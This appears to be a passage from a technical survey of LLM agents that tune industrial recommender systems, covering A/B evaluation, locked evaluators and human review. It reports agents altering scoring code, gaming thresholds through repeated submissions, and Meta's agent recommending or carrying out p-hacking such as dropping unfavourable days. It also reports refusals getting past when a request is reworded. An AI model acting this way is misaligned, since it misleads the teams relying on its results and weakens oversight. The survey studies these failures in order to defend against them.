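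The budget limit is the firmest safeguard because the optimiser enforces it whatever the language model proposes. It limits Meta's computing costs, but settings within budget can still make the feed worse. The limit on the size of each change reduces the damage from one bad decision. Azhar and colleagues also mention safety constraints without specifying them, and they describe no automatic reversal rule. The language model decides whether to undo a change that performed badly, and a person supervises its decisions and their effects. Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to gradually replace this supervision, and they list stronger guardrails as future work.

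When no A/B result is available, CORAL's loop learns by comparing the period before a change with the period after it. These three-day periods can contain different numbers of weekend days. If people use a service 5% more at weekends, Friday to Sunday will look 3.3% better than Monday to Wednesday even if the change had no effect. That difference is about 20 times the gain CORAL eventually achieved. Even with a control group, three days are too short to reveal effects that build up over weeks.

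### A fixed reference for a changing policy

An A/B test of CORAL's third-round settings measures those settings. It cannot measure "the effect of CORAL", because the settings change about 120 times a year and each version has its own effect. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference in cycle $t$ between users on the current settings and a reference group. A company can instead estimate the average so far:

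$$\bar\delta_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

This describes the loop as a whole, including its mistakes. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026), a paper on models that learn from a stream of data, uses a confidence sequence for a running average of this kind and doesn't require the effect to stay constant. For a recommender, the calculation must also allow for the same people appearing in every cycle, since a chance difference between the groups will persist.

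The choice of which version to compare against matters more than the formula. If each version is compared only with the one before it, a loss of 0.02% per cycle is too small to notice but adds up to about 2.4% in a year. The company can detect the accumulated loss by keeping one group on the settings used before the loop began. It has to choose this group at random and prevent the agent from changing the group's settings.

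The average can hide recent harm. If the loop gains 0.20% in each of its first 20 cycles and then loses 0.20% in each later cycle, the average stays positive for another 60 days. The company therefore needs a second alarm for the latest cycles. Repeating an ordinary test with a 2.5% false-alarm rate every cycle would cause about three false reversals a year, so this alarm also needs a sequential correction.

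A frozen reference becomes less useful as it ages. If the old settings perform worse over time, the gap between the reference and the agent can widen even when the agent has stopped improving anything. That gap fairly compares CORAL with doing nothing, but engineers retuned the system from time to time before CORAL. A second reference group, whose settings engineers update every few months, would show whether the agent does better than the engineers would.

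The frozen settings are also a safe fallback because the company has current results for them. The agent's previous version may have caused the harm, and an older one may no longer suit the service. When the company reverts to the frozen settings, it should pause the agent too. CORAL's memory covers only nine days, so an agent left running could lose the record of why the company withdrew a setting and propose it again.

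## Keeping the tests out of the optimiser's control

A frozen reference group is useful only if the agent cannot change its settings. Likewise, a test of a candidate policy is useful only if the agent cannot change the data, metric, dates or scoring code. If it can choose these after seeing the results, a useless policy can pass even though every calculation is correct.

Suppose a policy has no effect, each day's result is independent and equally noisy, and the company looks for a significant gain at the usual 95% level. The chance of finding one depends on what the system may choose afterwards:

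| Choice made after seeing the results | Chance of a significant gain |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Which day of 14 to leave out | 6% |
| Which two days of 14 to leave out | 12% |
| Which seven days in a row to use, out of 28 | about 19% |
| Which of 20 independent metrics to report | 40% |
| How the scoring code works | up to 100% |

Statistical corrections can allow for such choices only if someone knows how many comparisons took place. A system that controls the analysis may record only the last comparison. Some agents have also directly altered the scoring code.

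### Who proposes and who decides

Several industrial systems from 2026 deal with this by dividing the work. A language model proposes a change, and fixed code computes the result and decides whether to adopt it:

$$x_t = \text{agent}(\text{history}), \qquad r_t = E(x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = D(s_t, x_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the proposal in round $t$, $E$ the evaluation, $r_t$ its result, $s_t$ the current state of the system and $D$ the decision rule. The agent controls $x_t$ but not $E$ or $D$.

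The design also appears outside ranking. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes it as "Agents propose state changes; the Harness commits them", where the harness is the software that runs the agents' commands and keeps their records. The harness checks each submission against the agent's role, the current stage of work and the versions of the inputs, then runs it with frozen settings. A submission that passes follows the protocol and can run, but it may still be a bad idea. The agents are instructed to use only the inputs they receive, which is a weaker safeguard than a permission that the software enforces.

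In NetEase's AutoLR, agents with different specialities propose changes, criticise one another's proposals and write the code. For each session, engineers set the metrics and their weights, the guardrails, and which code the agents may edit. Before training starts, a read-only check sends back any proposal that would change the objective or the evaluation logic. Fixed code then runs the training, extracts the metrics and updates the repository.

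The agents also rank candidates for the next trial, but only within a list produced by fixed code. Before training the top candidate, the controller scores it on several features, including the past success rate of similar changes, calculated as $(\text{successes}+1)/(\text{attempts}+2)$. A direction that worked in its only trial therefore scores two-thirds on this feature instead of 100%.

Engineers choose which packages enter live A/B tests, and a meeting called Launch Review decides on full release. In the long term, Zhang and colleagues aim to automate the live experiments and the rollout as well.

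*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that places similar limits on Kuaishou's agents for model research. The agents may redesign a model, but they may not change how the company collects the model's inputs or what the model has to predict. An agent that could change what the model predicts could lower the prediction error by choosing an easier target. A separate auditing agent reviews each proposal without sharing the proposer's conversation. People control deployment and approve any changes that the agents propose to their own tools and instructions. Without that approval, the agents could gradually loosen their own limits.

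Lin, Lan and colleagues describe another industrial system, PILOT, in a 2026 technical report. According to Zhang and colleagues, PILOT leaves statistical decisions, permission checks and lasting changes to deterministic services, which return the same output for the same input. One controlled component updates the record of what stage each piece of work has reached. An agent in a design like this can request a verdict but cannot supply its own p-value or mark its own experiment as passed. Engineers can rerun a disputed decision and get the same answer.

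### Code that runs but breaks the test

Even when the scoring code is protected, a fault in a candidate can make its score misleading. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) call such faults "semantic silent failures" in *NOVA*, a paper on an agent system for Tencent's advertising models. The code compiles and trains but breaks a rule that any sound recommender must follow. One example is target leakage, in which the model's inputs reveal the answer. A model that predicts purchases might receive a field that the company fills in only after a purchase. Its offline score would be excellent, but the field would be empty when the model ranked items for a live user.

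In each round, NOVA writes four candidate changes to a model. A language model checks them against written rules from research papers, earlier mistakes and a store of past work, and rejects any that break one. Four other language models rank the remaining changes. The best one gets a quick test of whether it runs, then full training. Scripts measure the model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random purchase above a random non-purchase. A round passes if AUC rises by at least 0.10 percentage points.

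Liu and colleagues compared NOVA with other automated methods under the same limit on training runs, and with engineers' past records, which had no such limit:

| Task | NOVA | Best other automated method | Engineers' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting a model's structural settings | 53.3% | 29.2% | 49.2% |
| Adding modules from research papers | 51.7% | 28.3% | 31.0% |

They then removed one part of NOVA at a time on the second task. Three engineers independently judged every candidate, so the last column does not depend on NOVA's own check:

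| Part removed | Rounds that passed | Rounds with no valid candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| Semantic check | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Ranking of the survivors | 11.4% | 20.0% |
| Memory and feedback within a task | 23.8% | 42.9% |
| Store of past work | 14.3% | 47.6% |

These figures probably come from few rounds. Twenty tasks of up to ten rounds each could have given 200, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of rounds if each reduced version had only 19 to 35 rounds and the full system had 60. If those totals are right and the rounds were independent, the drop after removing the semantic check is still about three standard errors, but the 15-point drop in pass rate after removing the step that summarises the research paper could be chance.

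The results are also only weak evidence that the check protects the score. Leakage raises offline AUC, so if many rejected candidates had leaked the answer, removing the check should have raised the pass rate. The pass rate fell, which suggests that most of the faults wasted training runs instead of inflating scores, and the check is still useful for avoiding those runs.

One fault got past both the rules and the quick test. In the third round of one task, part of the training objective compared predictions for one goal with labels for another. The gain was disappointing, so NOVA inspected the code, found the error and added a rule against it, but an error that raised the score might not have prompted an inspection. By the sixth round, AUC on the main goal had risen by 0.15 points.

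Tencent tested the sixth-round model on 5% of its traffic for six days, with users assigned at random. The value of goods sold rose by 1.25%, 1.70% and 2.02% on three goals, all statistically significant. The test supports the selected model, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the semantic check, and six days is too short to learn much about lasting effects.

### Limits on the size of a change

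Shopee's Sortify publishes new ranking weights about every four hours, without a person approving each set. People set the objective and the constraints when the system enters a market and seldom change them. Instead of choosing the ranking weights, the language model adjusts two kinds of number that guide a conventional search:

| Adjustment | Limit in one round |
|---|---|
| Correction to a forecast of the online effect | Up to 10 percentage points either way |
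| Multiplier on the penalty for breaking a constraint | 0.5 to 2 |

The model must cite past rounds as evidence for each adjustment. Cheng and colleagues state the limits in the prompt and also enforce them in code, which reduces any larger number to the limit. The code also rejects adjustments to unknown metrics and keeps the penalties within a set range, for example 1,000 to 80,000. If the model takes longer than five minutes or returns unreadable output, Sortify leaves both numbers unchanged.

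These limits stop a single absurd answer from doing great damage, but they are wide. Ten points is more than any change in sales value that Sortify measured in its first market. Errors can also accumulate, because the routine correction removes only about 20% of a forecast error each round. If the language model pushed a forecast ten points the wrong way every round, the error would grow to about 50 points before the correction offset each new push.

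The "no change" fallback also applies only to the language model's adjustments. The search still runs and publishes new weights, so the fallback does not help if the constraints are wrong or a few hours of data are misleading.

### Correct numbers, selective questions

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ABTest Agent, which helps employees fetch and diagnose experiment results but leaves the launch decision to people. The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, while fixed code computes every reported quantity. If an employee asks for a report each morning on an experiment's progress, the model first looks up which dates have data, and the tools reject dates outside the experiment. The system's instructions require a data check with every result. Software releases the report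 only if each section is complete and every table and figure comes from an approved tool.

The agent has 97 skills, which are stored instructions for combining tools. Of these, 52 concern trust in a result:

| Purpose | Skills |
|---|---|
| Statistical validity | 17 |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 14 |
| Correct assignment of users to groups | 9 |
| Readiness of the data | 6 |
| Incidents and on-call work | 6 |

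Only 12 skills cover the analysis of results, although 45% of requests are for such analysis. In one case, the agent was asked about a strange metric and found in ten minutes that it counted some events twice on days when the experiment changed versions. Daley and colleagues estimate that the question would otherwise have gone unanswered for a day.

The agent was less accurate when it drafted answers for a question forum, where it did not have to follow a template or supply evidence. Daley and colleagues take this as the clearest sign that the report rules work. However, they give no figures, a language model graded the answers, and forum questions may be harder than requests for results. They also acknowledge that the design has no way to flag when the model fails to load a relevant skill.

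Fixed code did not stop p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended such techniques, including leaving out days with unfavourable results. Some employees asked for them directly, and these requests occasionally succeeded. One employee asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result for the treatment group. Another knew that removing a certain date would make the result significant and asked the agent to look for a valid reason to do so.

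The design lets the language model and its user choose the question after seeing the answers, which is an error even if the tools calculate every one of those results correctly. Daley and colleagues compare this behaviour to sycophancy, since the agent tries to please someone who hopes for a positive result. Refusals may not be reliable either. They cite a 2026 study by Asher and colleagues in which coding agents refused to p-hack but complied when the request was reworded.

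An analyst could always do the same by hand, but the agent can try another metric or week in seconds.

### Fixing the analysis beforehand

Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments extended after someone has seen the results, whether an employee asked for them or the agent proposed them. The audit separates exploration from confirmation, so people may look anywhere when they are debugging, but a launch should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed before the experiment began.

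For a ranking policy, the advance record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Success metric | Time in the app, significantly higher |
| Guardrail | Return visits, lower end of the interval above −0.10% |
| Duration | Each user's first 14 days on the policy |
| Exclusions | Days with a logging fault, confirmed by engineers who have not seen the lift |
| Extension | None |

The record needs an entry on exclusions because data from some days are unusable. Whoever excludes a day should not know which policy benefits, and should exclude it for both groups. A company can enforce the record by having the launch page run only the recorded analysis, using a copy of the record that the agent cannot edit. The agent can still find that the policy did especially well in the third week, but that finding, like the winner of any other search, needs to be tested in a new experiment.

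The same division suits agents that learn from live results. Kuaishou's A/B Agent proposes a strategy and uses its results to refine the next one. Jiang and colleagues report one strategy that ran for two days, with a 95% interval of 0.38% to 5.43% for one of its gains. Results this uncertain can guide exploration, but launching the best strategy from several short rounds is much riskier unless that strategy then passes a longer test with fixed criteria.

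Daley and colleagues do not report how often p-hacking occurred, how many cases the audit caught, or whether such requests became rarer. They show that the problem exists, but not that the audit solves it. An audit of finished sessions may also come too late if the team has already launched the policy, and it does not cover what employees calculate without the agent.

### Checks as targets

An agent may learn to optimise against a check even if it cannot edit it. In the earlier AutoLR example with invented noise, a useless candidate had a 4.8% chance of crossing the threshold. If the errors were independent, an agent that submitted 20 slightly different versions would get at least one past it about 63% of the time. With GEARS, an agent that knew the 15% limit on movement between segments could try different features until one measured 14.9%.

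Some evidence suggests that withholding information from the optimiser makes the tests harder to game. In the Quran recitation study, the memorised answers disappeared after the researchers hid some of the data and the correct answers, although other changes may have contributed. The evidence for locking the evaluator is more direct. *RewardHackingAgents* found that locking cut inflated scores to about zero. However, it does not stop an agent from repeatedly submitting candidates to an evaluator that has not been tampered with.

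Keeping the reasons for rejection secret makes it harder for an agent to repair the fault. Removing NOVA's memory and feedback cut its pass rate from 51.7% to 23.8%, which suggests this drawback could be large. That drop overstates the effect of hiding the reasons alone, because NOVA also lost the record of test results and changes in AUC.

A company could explain some failures to the agent and hide others. An agent told that an input leaks the answer can remove the leak, but one told that return visits missed the margin by 0.01 points could use that to find a version that barely passes, perhaps by luck. It therefore makes sense to describe faults in the code fully, give only coarse scores on the search data, and give the agent no access to the final live test until the decision. The NOVA experiments do not compare this arrangement with full feedback or full secrecy.

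### Human review at high volume

People who approve hundreds of proposals a week may stop reading them closely. The system in *Auto-RecSys* (2026) can pause for a person at four points: choosing an idea, reviewing the code, starting the training and reviewing the results. Its autonomous mode skips all four. *Auto-RecSys* argues that autonomy becomes safer as confidence in the system's stored guidance grows. That depends on where the guidance comes from, because lessons from unreviewed runs could carry an early mistake into later runs.

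One safeguard is to have people make the few decisions that affect users. *AgenticRecTune* (2026), which describes agents that tune a recommender's settings, requires a person's review before any live A/B test but lets the agents schedule the test and collect its results. NetEase recorded only nine Launch Reviews of AutoLR's candidates over several months, few enough for people to examine carefully. Airbnb's review process stopped about five of the 25 experiments it flagged each month, so at that volume human review did more than confirm the software's decisions.

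There is less evidence about reviewers who work with agents. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many packages engineers or Launch Review turned down. Ao and colleagues considered the 16 runs in Tencent's pilot of another agent platform too few to report an approval rate. Even a high approval rate could mean either careless reviewers or good candidates. A company can tell the difference by occasionally adding a candidate with a known fault and checking whether reviewers reject it before it reaches users.

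Human authority also fails when people trust the wrong evidence. OpenAI's staff had the final say over the sycophantic GPT-4o update and released it because they gave the A/B results more weight than the testers' doubts.

### Bad criteria, perfectly applied

Fixed code makes a decision repeatable, but the rule behind it can still be wrong. AutoLR's controller, for example, applied its uncalibrated threshold consistently. The archive records which threshold applied for 480 evaluations in one feed and for none in the other, so engineers could not fully reconstruct past decisions even though the code was deterministic.

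Sortify's penalties show how a harmless-looking rule can drift. After a round that breaks a constraint, the code multiplies the penalty by $e^{0.25}$, an increase of 28%. After a round that respects it, the code multiplies the penalty by $e^{-0.08}$, a cut of 8%. The penalty stays level only if the share of rounds with a violation is

$$\frac{0.08}{0.25 + 0.08} = 24\%$$

If noise in a few hours of data makes a harmless setting appear to break a constraint more often than that, this rule will push the penalty up to its ceiling unless the language model intervenes. Cheng and colleagues made tightening faster because they consider a violation worse than an overly strict constraint. That preference is reasonable, but the rule does not distinguish a real violation from one that only appears because of noise.

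Kuaishou's model research has a different weakness. It scores each experiment by its best round, and by that measure 560 of 636 experiments (88%) beat the business baseline. But if an experiment had five useless rounds, each as noisy as a single measurement of the baseline, the best of them would still beat the baseline 83% of the time. The agents could benefit from this without touching the scoring code, because the rule gave them several attempts. Yang and colleagues also report a stricter comparison with every earlier model in the same line of work. In their longest-running setting, 7 of 77 refinements and 5 of 120 combinations set a new best. Five live A/B tests also found gains, so some of the improvements were probably real.

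The best-supported response is to test the criterion on candidates known to have no effect. Lindon and colleagues did this at Netflix by simulating comparisons of identical software versions, and found that the ordinary tests raised false alarms. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a search that includes a similar measurement in every round. Each round trains seven candidates and one variance probe, a run that measures random variation, and the threshold for a win is tied to the probe. The probe uses an eighth of the training jobs. If the noise stayed the same throughout the 131 reported rounds, its standard deviation could have been estimated from the probes to within about 12%.

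A company can also send such probes through the whole gate as if they were candidates. With a false-pass rate of 4.8%, about six of 131 would get through, and engineers would learn that the threshold was too low without waiting for a bad release. Zhang and colleagues recommend blocking promotion whenever the system has no current estimate of the noise. This would sometimes delay a good candidate, which could wait in the archive until someone measured the noise, while the baseline stayed unchanged.
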